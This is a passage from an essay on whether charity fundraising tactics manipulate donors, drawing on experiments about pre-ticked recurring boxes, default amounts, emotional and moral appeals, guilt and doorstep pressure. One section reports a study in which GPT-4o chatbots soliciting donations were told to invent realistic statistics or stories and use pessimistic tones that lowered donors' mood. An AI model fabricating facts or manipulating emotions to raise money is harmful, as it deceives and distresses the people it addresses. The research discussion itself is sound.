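The extra refunds came to about 7% of the extra money, but some of the other 93% may also have been unintentional. To get a refund, a donor has to notice the charge, realize that it is recurring, learn that she can ask for the money back and decide that it is worth the trouble. Someone who has lost $15 to a candidate she likes may well let it go. She may also cancel the remaining payments without reclaiming the earlier ones. About 44% of the weekly series ended before election day, though some of these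 were probably separate gifts that happened to fall a week apart.

The main analysis also stops on election day, so it leaves out donors who found the charges on a statement later in November. Posner and colleagues mention a pilot laboratory study in which about half of the people shown a similar box, which committed them to a purchase, did not notice it. If the same were true of the campaigns' donors, some $22 million of the extra money would have been accidental. This figure is only illustrative, since a laboratory purchase is not a donation, but it shows how far refunds could understate regret.

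On this evidence, the weekly box meets the hidden-influence criterion for a large but unknown share of the donors it affected. The others saw the tick and were content to leave it. A month after *The New York Times* reported on the boxes, the bipartisan Federal Election Commission unanimously recommended that Congress ban them for political donations.

### Amounts already filled in

A charity can also fill in the donation amount in advance. The donor can hardly miss this default, because the amount is the main thing she came to decide.

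*Defaults and Donations* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment on Betterplace, Germany's largest website for charitable donations. Over 11 months and about 680,000 visits to the donation page, the researchers randomly set the amount field to €10, €20, €50 or zero. Visitors could type in any other amount, and those who saw zero had to do so before they could give.

| Amount filled in | Share of visitors who gave | Change in share of donors giving exactly that amount | Raised per visitor |
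|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35% | – | €1.69 |
| €10 | 3.39% | +6.4 points | €1.70 |
| €20 | 3.35% | +10.2 points | €1.68 |
| €50 | 3.23% | +6.5 points | €1.77 |

Each default led more donors to give exactly the amount shown, but the differences in total money raised could be due to chance. About two thirds of the extra €10 gifts came from people who would otherwise have given more. The extra €50 gifts came mostly from people who would otherwise have given less. Slightly fewer visitors gave anything when €50 was the default, though that drop could also be due to chance. The defaults changed what hundreds of people gave, but a fundraiser who looked only at the totals would conclude that they had no effect.

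The same page asked donors to add a tip for the website itself, and here a higher default did bring in more money. Tips averaged 2.9% of the donation when the page suggested 5%, and 4.8% when it suggested 15%. The higher suggestion put off only a few more people, and it didn't reduce what donors gave to the charities. Altmann and colleagues think donors paid less attention to the tip than to the donation, or were less sure what a normal tip was and took the default as advice.

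Other experiments with suggested amounts have had different net results. *When Should the Ask be a Nudge?* (Urminsky and Goswami, 2016) reports eight studies with 11,508 participants. A low default led more people to give but reduced the average gift, and these effects sometimes cancelled out, but in the paper's field experiment defaults increased revenue. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues changed one of the suggested amounts on a PayPal donation page in an experiment with more than 400,000 users. Replacing the $75 option with $200 raised more money, while replacing it with $10 brought in more donors.

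Urminsky and Goswami also found that any default weakened the effect of other information, such as positive facts about the charity. If that finding holds up, it is a better reason to worry about suggested amounts than their effect on revenue. A donor who would have given more after reading that the charity was effective may instead give £20 because that was the suggested amount.

Charities can also show different amounts to different people. The UB School of Management, where Goswami taught, passed on advice that nonprofits divide their mailing lists by giving history and suggest different amounts to each group. A donor sees the amount but not that the charity chose it for her. Susser and colleagues think this kind of targeting makes hidden influence worse. Still, asking a student for less than a banker is hardly sinister, and many donors would guess that a charity remembers what they gave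 last year.

Defenders of defaults often say that a form has to start out in some state, so the designer may as well choose a helpful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. A website can also leave the amount to the donor, as Betterplace did when it set the starting amount to zero, and it raised about as much money that way. A box for monthly giving can likewise start unticked.

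### Three ways to leave a default alone

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Priya each give the net charity £10 through the page with the ticked box, and all three leave it ticked. Ruth never saw the box. Tom saw it and took it as a sign that most supporters give monthly, without realizing that the charity had ticked it because people tend to leave ticks alone. Priya saw it, knew how defaults work and couldn't be bothered to change it.

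The charity's records show three identical monthly gifts, but Ruth is the only donor who never made a decision about monthly giving. She also has a false belief about what she is paying, so her case is manipulation by the trickery criterion too. Tom did decide, but he doesn't know how the tick affected him, and the charity has misled him if few of its supporters give monthly. Nothing is hidden from Priya. If she could have removed the tick with one click, not bothering to do so suggests that she doesn't much mind paying. If the charity made her telephone an office to remove it, the objection would be to that obstacle.

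Posner and colleagues' results suggest that many donors were like Ruth. Betterplace's donors were probably more like Tom, at least when choosing the main amount. They had to enter their payment details and confirm the gift. The page showed the total including the tip, and changing the amount took almost no effort. Altmann and colleagues conclude that requiring websites to show add-on costs clearly would probably not eliminate the effect of defaults, since Betterplace's donors could already see the total.

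### Telling donors about the default

The philosopher Luc Bovens conjectured that nudges of this kind "work best in the dark". Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues tested this with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* They gave €10 each to 214 students in Rotterdam, who could keep it or contribute some of it to a fund that buys and retires permits to emit carbon dioxide. A control group typed in an amount. The other students saw a button for giving €8 and another marked "Different amount".

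Some of the students who saw the €8 button also read that the default "might have an influence on your decision". Others read that it was "meant to encourage higher contributions", and a third group read both statements. The default increased contributions. Students who read about its purpose, alone or together with its possible influence, still contributed significantly more than the control group, but the result was unclear for students who read only about the influence. Contributions did not differ significantly among the groups that saw the default, and the students who read the disclosures did not report feeling more manipulated or angrier.

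With only about 43 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. It also included no one like Ruth. Every student had to press either the €8 button or the one beside it, so nobody could contribute €8 by overlooking something. People like Tom could read in the disclosures how the default might affect them.

Later research has added similar evidence. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, 88% of them about defaults. On average, people who had read a disclosure were more likely to do what the nudge encouraged than people who had not. *Transparent by choice: Proactive disclosures increase compliance with digital defaults* reports the same pattern when whoever set the default volunteers the information.

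A warning about a default can strengthen its effect, because a sentence explaining that the default is there to raise money for the climate also gives people a reason to donate. Some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may come from that extra appeal. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that sees no default, and few of the studies had one. When Bruns and colleagues limited their meta-analysis to those that did, disclosure no longer had a significant effect in either direction. Only two of the publications reported field experiments.

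Telling people how a default works doesn't seem to weaken it much, at least when they can already see it. Telling them about a box they would otherwise miss is likely to have a larger effect. No one has tested putting "We will charge your card every week until November 3" in large type beside the donate button on the campaign websites. The notice would probably reduce the extra money sharply, because donors like Ruth would untick the box.

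If a default still works when disclosed, it isn't manipulative by the hidden-influence criterion, because the donor knows what the charity is doing and why. That doesn't show the undisclosed version was harmless. Strudler's condition doesn't show this either, because an influence that doesn't depend on donors' ignorance might still be manipulation of some other kind. Susser and colleagues could say that the charity hid something donors were entitled to know, and that it should have told them even if they would probably have agreed.

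People can't always correct for an influence they know about. Equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them, and a donor may know that the default of €20 is pulling her toward that amount and still feel that it is about right. Someone who thinks manipulation means bypassing reason could therefore object to the default even though it is disclosed. But if the donor gives €20 because she trusts the charity's suggestion, or because she doesn't care whether she gives €20 or €25, it is hard to see what the charity has done wrong.

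There is little evidence that being open about a visible suggested amount reduces donations, so the experiments make secrecy about it hard to defend. Being open about a pre-ticked monthly donation box may reduce donations a great deal, which gives a charity, or a computer program rewarded for long-run revenue, an incentive to keep donors from noticing it. The charity can find out how much it depends on their inattention by unticking the box for a random half of its visitors and asking all new monthly donors, a week later, what they think they signed up for.

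## Appeals to emotion and appeals to argument

A charity can use a photograph of a starving child without hiding anything from donors or exaggerating her hunger. People who still object usually say the photograph works on donors' feelings instead of their judgment. This is the bypassed-reason criterion for manipulation, and how many appeals it rules out depends on how literally we take "bypass".

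### Strict and loose readings

On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if the person doesn't deliberate at all. The usual illustration is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes by too fast to see and the viewer then buys a Coke. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, mentions a more extreme case, in which a dean has psychologists brainwash a professor, Beth, into loving hard work.

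Fundraisers do not have the powers that popular accounts attribute to hypnosis and subliminal messages, which are almost certainly exaggerated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If manipulation must bypass reason, none of the everyday tactics the encyclopedia lists, from guilt trips to emotional blackmail, would count. Even a lie would not count, because a liar relies on his victim to draw conclusions from what he says. Gorin describes a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to religious voters. The candidate needs those voters to reason that he is like them and so deserves their support. Of the net charity's three pages, only the one with the ticked box comes close to bypassing reason, because some donors never see the box.

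Read loosely, "bypassing reason" covers any non-rational influence on a decision. The guilt line would then be manipulative, but so would smart clothes at a job interview and any appeal to the Golden Rule, which relies on people imagining how it would feel to be treated the same way. We could avoid this result by counting some feelings as reasons, which is plausible, since sadness can help a person notice something that matters. But we would then have to decide which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is the question the criterion was meant to settle.

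Several philosophers have tried to keep the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason while dropping the word "bypass". Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation involves non-rational influences that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". On this view, a photograph that makes a donor notice suffering she had been ignoring would be acceptable. Massimo Renzo says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. If a fundraiser makes a donor feel worthless and she gives £10 to feel better, she may have done the right thing for the wrong reason, because she didn't give for the sake of the nets her money will buy.

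Gorin thinks manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it damages anyone's reasoning. He imagines a candidate called Green who cares only about global warming. Green adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, wins, and then aggressively carries out climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks Green manipulated her voters even if the popular policies were also the right ones, so that people had good reason to vote for them.

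We can explain what Green did wrong without Gorin's definition. She hid her real priority from people who would have wanted to know it. The charity that used scores to choose its true sentence about nets isn't necessarily hiding anything similar.

Hanna and Renzo face a different problem because they have to say which reasons count. A reader with £10 has a self-interested reason to keep it and perhaps a moral reason to give it away. A photograph that moves her to give may make her respond worse to the self-interested reason and better to the moral one. Almost every request for a donation raises this problem, because the fundraiser is asking the donor to put someone else's interests ahead of her own.

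### One named child against the numbers

Psychologists have tried to separate feeling from calculation in real donations. The best-known attempt is by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. In their first experiment, they paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 in one-dollar bills for completing a survey about technology. Each person then privately read a letter asking for some of the money for Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Others had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger.

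Half the participants first read a short lesson about research on giving, which taught them that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. The lesson used the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted more than $700,000 in donations.

| Average gift out of $5 | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the bias | $1.26 | $1.36 |

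The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. Three further experiments supported this result. In one, rewording the lesson to say that people react *less* to statistics made no difference, so participants had probably not taken the original wording as a hint to give Rokia less. In another, with 159 people, participants gave an average of $2.38 when shown only Rokia's picture, $1.14 when shown only statistics, and $1.43 when shown both. In the last, people answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings before reading the letter. Those who answered questions about their feelings and then read about Rokia gave an average of $2.34, while the other three groups averaged between $1.19 and $1.54.

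A little thought undid the effect of Rokia's picture, but this doesn't show that the picture bypassed reason. Thinking may have corrected an excess of sympathy, or it may have suppressed a response that a hungry child deserved. Small and colleagues say there is no correct amount to give, so they don't claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little. They see bias only in treating similar lives differently. They also suggest that deliberation might increase giving in other cases, such as when donors feel little immediate sympathy for foreigners in need.

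The evidence that feelings caused the difference is also incomplete. Participants in the first experiment rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The ratings did predict gifts better among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). The Rokia letter also promised that any money would go to her, when the gifts went to Save the Children, so some of its effect may have come from a false belief.

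### The effect fails to replicate

Later research has cast doubt on whether naming a victim raises more money at all. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's response, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in responses. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who has worked on two replications in this area, pointed out in a peer review that the three largest studies in that set found almost nothing. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

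When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies and corrected for publication bias, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002. Their Bayes factor of 14.93 means that the data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one.

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) also repeated Small and colleagues' research and found no support for the effect. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, gives the effect size as a partial eta squared of .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. At the upper end, the choice between a named victim and statistics would explain 0.3% of the variation. Feldman calls this a conceptual replication, meaning it tested the same idea without copying the original procedure exactly.

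Majumder, Tai and colleagues followed a different classic experiment more closely in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024). Their 2,003 American participants, tested online, were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

If Rokia's picture did not raise more money than the statistics, there was no extra sympathy for the lesson to remove, so the results about deliberation are doubtful too. A critic can't use them to show that photographs overpower donors' judgment. However, these experiments mostly compare one kind of appeal with another, so a photograph that does no better than statistics might still raise more than no appeal.

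### Arguments that raise money

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested a photograph against a philosophical argument and against no appeal. They entered American adults in a draw for $100 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a highly rated poverty charity if they won, with the pledges binding. The checks for attention and speed were passed by 975 people.

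The argument came from the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost everyone thinks we should save a child drowning in a shallow pond in front of us, and most people agree that distant lives matter just as much. According to the text, people evolved in small groups, which may be why faraway suffering moves us less. Its conclusion was that we should spend some of our spare money on helping poor children. The emotional appeal included a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped.

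| Appeal | Average pledge from the $100 prize | Share who pledged anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.66 | 80.6% |
| Argument | $41.83 | 83.8% |
| Photograph of Aisha | $45.51 | 86.5% |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 | 83.4% |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 | 86.7% |

The photograph clearly did better than no appeal (p = .002). The evidence for the argument is weaker, because its p-value of .036 comes from a one-tailed test, which detects a difference only in the predicted direction. The result would not have been significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. The argument and the photograph did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally effective. The standard errors are compatible with the photograph raising anywhere from about $3 less to about $10 more than the argument.

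Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that "rational" and "emotional" are rough labels. People who read the argument rated themselves about as upset as people who saw Aisha (1.76 and 1.70 on the same scale), and more upset than people who saw no appeal (1.46). The argument, after all, asks readers to imagine a child drowning. On the loose reading of the bypassed-reason criterion, Singer's argument would therefore also be manipulative.

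*Demanding the Morally Demanding* (Grodeck and Schoenegger, 2022) provides stronger evidence for moral arguments. In two online experiments, with 2,500 and 1,200 participants, people could give any part of £1 they had earned to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. A text about global poverty and readers' ability to help raised the share who gave by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. Total donations rose by 52% and 43%. The control group in the first experiment read about parliamentary procedure, so part of the increase may have come from thinking about poverty rather than from the argument.

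Some participants also read that they "should" give, or that they were "morally obligated" to. Neither statement had a detectable effect beyond that of the argument. For the stronger one, Grodeck and Schoenegger could rule out a change of more than 10% in how often people gave in the first experiment, and 7.5% in the second. People who had just read two paragraphs of argument may have paid little attention to one more sentence, so the statement might have more effect on its own. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that the important question was whether giving really is obligatory, not whether saying so raises money. The same objection applies to appeals to guilt.

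### Guilt and suspicion

Evidence on guilt appeals is thinner, and much of it concerns what people say they would give. The review *Guilt in Marketing Research* (2014) describes researchers as divided over whether making people feel guilty is effective persuasion.

People also know what advertisers are doing. Hibbert, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Guilt appeals*, showed people charity advertisements and surveyed them about their knowledge of persuasion tactics, their knowledge of charities and how guilty they felt. The study drew on the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that people learn how advertisers try to influence them and use that knowledge to interpret later advertisements. The International Centre for Behavioural Business Research's summary of this work says that viewers are not "empty vessels" and judge an advertisement partly by what they think of the organization behind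 it. If so, a donor who feels guilty is usually also thinking about why the charity wants her to feel that way, and the appeal has not bypassed her reason in the strict sense.

A donor who suspects manipulation may still be swayed by a guilt appeal. *An exploratory study of existential guilt appeals in charitable advertisements* used a television advertisement to arouse existential guilt, which people feel about being better off than others. Viewers' guilt was related to their intention to donate in much the same way whether or not they thought the advertiser was trying to manipulate them. The study isn't conclusive, since it used only one advertisement and asked about intentions, but its result resembles the finding that disclosing a default does little to weaken its effect.

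A viewer can also fully understand the tactic and still not know whether she should feel guilty. To judge that, she needs to know how bad the problem is and whether she has any responsibility for it. According to *Donors' Beliefs about Persuasion Episodes in Charity Advertising*, a thesis that repeated and extended Hibbert and colleagues' research after an earthquake in China, the original survey did not cover this knowledge.

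### Eight chatbot personalities

Chatbots let researchers vary the emotional tone of a whole conversation. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in Britain and the European Union talk for three minutes with a chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. The bots ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers told the pessimistic bots never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give, so they weren't giving their own money.

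| Outcome | Pessimistic bots compared with optimistic ones | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given | Somewhat higher | .05 |
| Trust in the bot | 0.22 points lower | .02 |
| Perceived competence of the bot | 0.37 points lower | < .001 |
| Participant's own mood | 1.85 points lower | < .0001 |
| Participant's feeling of control | 1.17 points lower | .01 |

Pessimism had statistically reliable negative effects, the clearest of which was a fall in mood. The increase in giving was not statistically reliable, because its p-value works out at about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold. The bot's attitude explained only about 1% of the variation in gifts. The eight personalities as a whole did not differ reliably (p = .07), nor did authoritative and submissive bots, or emotional and rational ones.

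Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have given more to relieve the bad mood the pessimistic bots had put them in, though they did not test this. Some of their other results fit this explanation poorly, since participants in a better mood gave more, by about 52 cents for each point on the mood scale, and those who trusted the bot more also gave more. If pessimistic bots do raise more money, they probably do it in some other way. A charity that compared these bots only on money raised might still choose a pessimistic one for a benefit that could be due to chance, and would miss the harm to people's mood.

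The experiment is a weak test of argument versus emotion. In a separate check with 193 people, fewer than half of those who talked to a pessimistic, rational bot recognized it as rational. The researchers also instructed every bot to make up realistic statistics or stories. If a real charity did this, its optimistic bots would be as deceptive as its pessimistic ones.

### When an emotion fits the facts

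Noggle's defense of vivid descriptions of starving children suggests that an emotion is legitimate if it fits the facts. Defenders of the repaired criteria could also accept this rule, which works fairly well for sadness at a real famine.

The rule can reasonably require that the emotion be about something real and that the charity not exaggerate it. It can't require sadness in proportion to the size of the disaster, because if one child's hunger deserves the sadness that a photograph causes, three million hungry children deserve more than anyone can feel.

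An emotion can also fit the facts and still mislead. Gorin describes officials who frighten the public into accepting a security bill when their real aim is to tighten their hold on power and enrich their patrons. Even if the danger were real, people's fear would be no reason to support a bill that did nothing about it. Similarly, sadness about a famine doesn't show that a particular charity is feeding anyone. Donors need evidence of that too, and a fundraiser who relies on them being too upset to ask for it makes them worse at responding to the reasons they have.

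Guilt is harder to justify than sadness, because it fits only if the person has done something wrong. The net charity's line, "Most people will close this page and forget these children," could make two readers feel equally guilty. Guilt would not fit Maya, who has lost her job and is behind on her rent. It would fit Leo, who promised the charity £50 after a sponsored run last spring and never paid.

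Maya owes the charity nothing and needs her £10 for rent. If guilt makes her give it away, guilt has distorted her decision, and the charity has manipulated her if it intended this. Leo owes the £50 he promised, so his guilt is deserved, and a fundraiser who reminds him of the promise is giving him a reason to pay. Most readers could spare £10 and have promised nothing. Whether they should feel guilty depends on whether comfortable people have a duty to give. Singer argues that they do, and many people disagree.

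So the same sentence can be fair to one reader and manipulative toward another. A charity that sends a guilt-inducing line to everyone can't know whose guilt is deserved, but it can test whether the line works mainly on people who owe something. It could randomly send either the line or a plain request to people with unpaid pledges and to people who gave generously last week. If the line raised just as much extra money from the recent donors, it would be producing guilt largely regardless of whether people deserved it, which is close to what Gorin means by failing to track reasons.

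Even deserved guilt should be proportionate to the wrong. Leo broke a promise to pay £50, but he didn't kill a child, and a fundraiser who tells him he did is trying to make him feel guiltier than he should. She could also phone him every evening until he pays. He might then send the £50 just to stop the calls, and whether his guilt was justified would hardly matter.

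## Social pressure and the freedom to refuse

A fundraiser who phones Leo every evening about his unpaid £50 makes it unpleasant for him to keep saying no, even if she tells him nothing false and hides nothing from him. Under the pressure criterion, this is manipulation as long as the pressure falls short of coercion.

One of the earliest versions of this idea comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Joel Feinberg similarly places ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force", with physical compulsion at one end, simple requests at the other and manipulation in between.

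Most of these philosophers say that pressure is sufficient for manipulation but don't say it is necessary, because requiring it would exclude tricks that pressure no one, such as the pre-ticked box.

It is hard to say how little pressure is enough to make a request manipulative. Almost any request made in person is slightly uncomfortable to refuse, so if any discomfort counted, asking a neighbor to sponsor a charity run would be manipulation. Rudinow avoided this by counting pressure only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness he supposes will leave the target unable to resist. That seems too narrow, since plenty of people who could resist a nagging collector give him money anyway. It would help to know how unpleasant refusing is, and economists have tried to estimate this in money.

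### A warning on the doorknob

For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent collectors, mostly students, to 7,668 households in well-off towns around Chicago. The collectors raised money either for La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, or for a hurricane research center in North Carolina that few residents knew.

Some households had no warning of the visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour when the collector would come. A third group found the same flyer with a box to check if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors did not knock if it was checked.

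A flyer announcing the visit should bring more people to the door if they mainly enjoy giving, but keep them away if they mainly give because they dislike refusing, especially when they can decline the visit by checking a box. In the experiment, 41% of households opened the door when they had no warning. The flyers reduced that share by 9% to 25%, with larger drops when the flyer had a box. About one household in ten checked the box.

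The plain flyer had no detectable effect on how many people gave. The flyer with the box reduced the share who gave by 28% to 42%, depending on the charity and the method of estimation. Gifts of $10 or less fell by about half, while larger gifts hardly changed. This suggests that many small donors gave to get through an awkward moment.

The drop in giving is less certain than the drop in doors opened. It is statistically significant for the two charities combined, but not for the hospital alone. The hospital's raw figures show slightly higher giving with the box, and the drop appears only after adjusting for who collected, where and on what day. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers did not run every version of the visit on every date, but relying on it makes the result more fragile.

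DellaVigna and colleagues considered other explanations. If the flyer had made the charities look second-rate, large gifts should have fallen too, but they did not. If people had wanted to give but disliked spending time with a stranger on the doorstep, some of them should have mailed a check or given online. Only one of the 7,668 households did. That is good evidence against a strong wish to give, though someone who would hand over $5 at the door may not bother to mail it or give online.

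### The price of saying no

To put a figure on the discomfort, DellaVigna and colleagues wrote down what a householder gains and loses when she opens the door. Leaving out gifts by mail, her satisfaction is

U = (W − g) + a·v(g) − s(g)

where W is the money she starts with and g is her gift. The term a·v(g) is the value she gets from giving, whether out of concern for the cause or warm glow, and s(g) is the social pressure cost. This cost is highest if she gives nothing. It falls in a straight line as her gift grows, and reaches zero at $10, the median donation. If nobody comes to the door, she pays no such cost.

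The researchers used a separate experiment to estimate how the dollar value of a visit affects whether people open the door. They asked other households to complete a survey, sometimes announcing the visit and offering $5 or $10. They estimated that a visit worth one dollar less to a householder makes her about 4 percentage points less likely to open the door. A householder who expects to lose $3.75 by refusing would therefore be 15 points less likely to open it. Only about a third of households seem to have noticed the flyer, so the drop among all those expecting to refuse would be about 5 points, close to the 4-point drop the collectors saw.

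Using all the data, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing cost $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane center. The second estimate is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

Suppose that refusing to give causes discomfort equivalent to losing $3.80, and that each dollar given, up to $10, removes 38 cents of that discomfort. Ben values each dollar he donates at 70 cents, so he loses 30 cents per dollar but avoids 38 cents of discomfort. He therefore gives $10, at which point no discomfort remains. This leaves him $3 worse off than if nobody had knocked, but refusing would have left him $3.80 worse off. The table compares him with three invented neighbors.

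| Householder | Value of each dollar donated | Gift without pressure | Gift to the collector | Effect of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 cents | $0 | $0 | −$3.80 |
| Ben | 70 cents | $0 | $10 | −$3.00 |
| Carla | $1.50 for the first $2, then 70 cents | $2 | $10 | −$1.40 |
| Sam | $1.50 for the first $20, then 70 cents | $20 | $20 | +$10.00 |

Carla likes the charity and would happily have given $2, but the pressure makes her give so much more that she would rather not have been home. Sam gives more than $10, so the pressure doesn't affect him.

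The researchers estimate that about 25 of every 100 people who gave to the hospital were like Ben and would have given nothing without the pressure. About 23 more were like Carla. The remaining 52 were glad of the visit, though some of them may also have given more than they would have liked.

### Who bears the cost

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that collectors' visits left households worse off by an average of $1.10 when they were for the hospital and 44 cents when they were for the hurricane center. These averages include households where no one came to the door. After paying the collectors, the hospital gained about 24 cents per household.

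Unhappy donors like Ben and Carla contribute to this loss, but people like Nora account for most of it. Roughly 34 out of 100 households opened the door to the hospital's collector and gave nothing. They lost $3.75 each, or about $129 in total. The loss for all 100 households was $110, so the seven or so donors must have gained about $19 as a group, because the gains of people like Sam outweighed the losses of the unhappy half.

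So most of the harm fell on people who kept their money. Nora had an unpleasant minute on her doorstep, but the collector didn't change her decision, so he at most tried and failed to manipulate her. The welfare estimate is a good measure of the nuisance the campaign caused, but a poor one of how many people it manipulated. The relevant cases for that are people like Ben and Carla, who made up about half of the donors but only 3 or 4 in every 100 households.

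These figures depend on the model. It assumes, for example, that refusing costs everyone the same, though some people can easily turn away a collector. Under other assumptions about how much people care about the charities, the cost of refusing the hospital ranged from $2.42 to $5.00. In every version, about half of the hospital's donors would have preferred no visit, and the average household was worse off.

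DellaVigna and colleagues also suggest that an opt-out box could help both households and charities. In their model, it halves the harm to households and slightly increases the money raised, because keen donors make sure to be home. But in the experiment, collectors raised about 30 cents less per household with the box than the $1.16 raised for the hospital without a flyer, a drop that was only marginally significant. A charity should offer the box because people want it, and shouldn't count on it to raise more money.

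### Shoppers who use the other door

Shoppers at a supermarket with several entrances can avoid a fundraiser by using another door, even without a flyer. For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) worked with the Salvation Army, whose bell ringers collect coins in red kettles outside American stores before Christmas. Over four days in December 2009, they placed ringers at one or both main doors of a store near Boston. In some periods the ringers kept silent and avoided eye contact. In others they tried to catch each shopper's eye and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today."

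| | Silent | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ringer at one door | 7.4 donors, $30 | 11.5 donors, $51 |
| Ringers at both doors | 12.4 donors, $63 | 19.0 donors, $91 |

The table gives the number of donors per 23 minutes and the money raised per 92 minutes. With one ringer, speaking to shoppers increased the number of donors by 55% and the money by 69%. It also led between a quarter and a third of the shoppers who would have used the ringer's door to go in another way. Few people avoided a ringer who stayed silent.

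Most of the shoppers who went another way would probably have refused to give. The ringer had at least as many donors when shoppers could easily avoid her as when a colleague covered the other main door. Few of those who avoided her can therefore have been willing to give, unless as many willing donors sought her out as avoided her.

The avoidance figures are partly inferred. Andreoni and colleagues discovered too late that shoppers could also get in through a recycling area around the corner, where they had not counted anyone, so they estimated its use from the number of people missing at the main doors. They later returned for four days with no ringers and found that traffic at the main doors was steady across the same time slots, which makes a coincidence unlikely. A repeat of the experiment in Alaska, with a different charity, also found avoidance, though less of it. It disappeared when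 the temperature fell to 0°F, so people did want to avoid the request, but not enough to take a longer walk in the bitter cold.

The detour to the recycling door was about 70 feet, which Andreoni and colleagues value at 8 cents of a shopper's time. A shopper who takes it to avoid being asked must expect the request to cost her at least that much. Although 8 cents is only a minimum, the gap between it and the $3.75 for householders is plausible, since a shopper can say "sorry" without slowing down, whereas a householder has to shut the door on someone.

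### Pressure or temptation

DellaVigna and colleagues treat the discomfort of refusing as a burden that the request imposes. Andreoni and colleagues think the request stirs up empathy. They compare a shopper who avoids the bell ringer to a dieter who avoids chocolate cake. The shopper has decided in the parking lot not to give today, and she knows that if someone looks at her and asks, she will either give or feel guilty. They argue that many people who avoid the request are generous and are trying to control their giving, so avoiding it doesn't show that someone is callous.

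Both accounts predict that people will avoid requests and that requests will raise money, but they differ on how a request affects the donor's decision. The collector has made one of Ben's options worse, and Ben reasons soundly in picking the best of what remains. In Raz's terms, this looks similar to coercion, but milder. The shopper, by contrast, does something she had decided against.

This matters for Noggle's 2025 account of pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. In cases of pressure, the mistake is weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgment of what is best. The shopper might fit this account, but Ben doesn't, because he makes no mistake. If DellaVigna and colleagues are right about most doorstep donors, Noggle would have to say that collectors rarely manipulate them, even when the donors would pay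 to make the collectors go away.

That conclusion is hard to accept. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient may also be making no mistake, since he values keeping his doctor happy. The objection is that the doctor made his own displeasure a consequence of refusing, when the patient's decision should have been about his health.

### Paying a dollar to leave

People can feel pressure even when nobody is applying it. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had students play a dictator game, in which they decided how much of $10 to give a stranger, who would then learn about the game and their decision. After deciding, the students got an unexpected offer to take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would receive nothing and never hear about the game.

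A purely selfish student should turn down this offer, because she can keep all $10 by playing. A student who wants the other person to have something should also turn it down, because she can keep $9 and give the other person $1. Yet 20 of 61 students took the offer, including 17 of the 43 who had just decided to give something away.

Dana and colleagues explain this by supposing that people dislike falling short of what others expect of them. They adapt a formula in which a player's satisfaction is

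U = X − g − k·|e − g|

where X is the money she has to divide, g is her gift, e is what she thinks the other person expects and k is how much she minds failing to meet that expectation. Take a student who thinks the other person expects $5, and for whom k is 2. Keeping everything is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to her, and giving $5 is worth 5, so she gives. But leaving with $9 is worth the full 9, since a person who has never heard of the game expects nothing.

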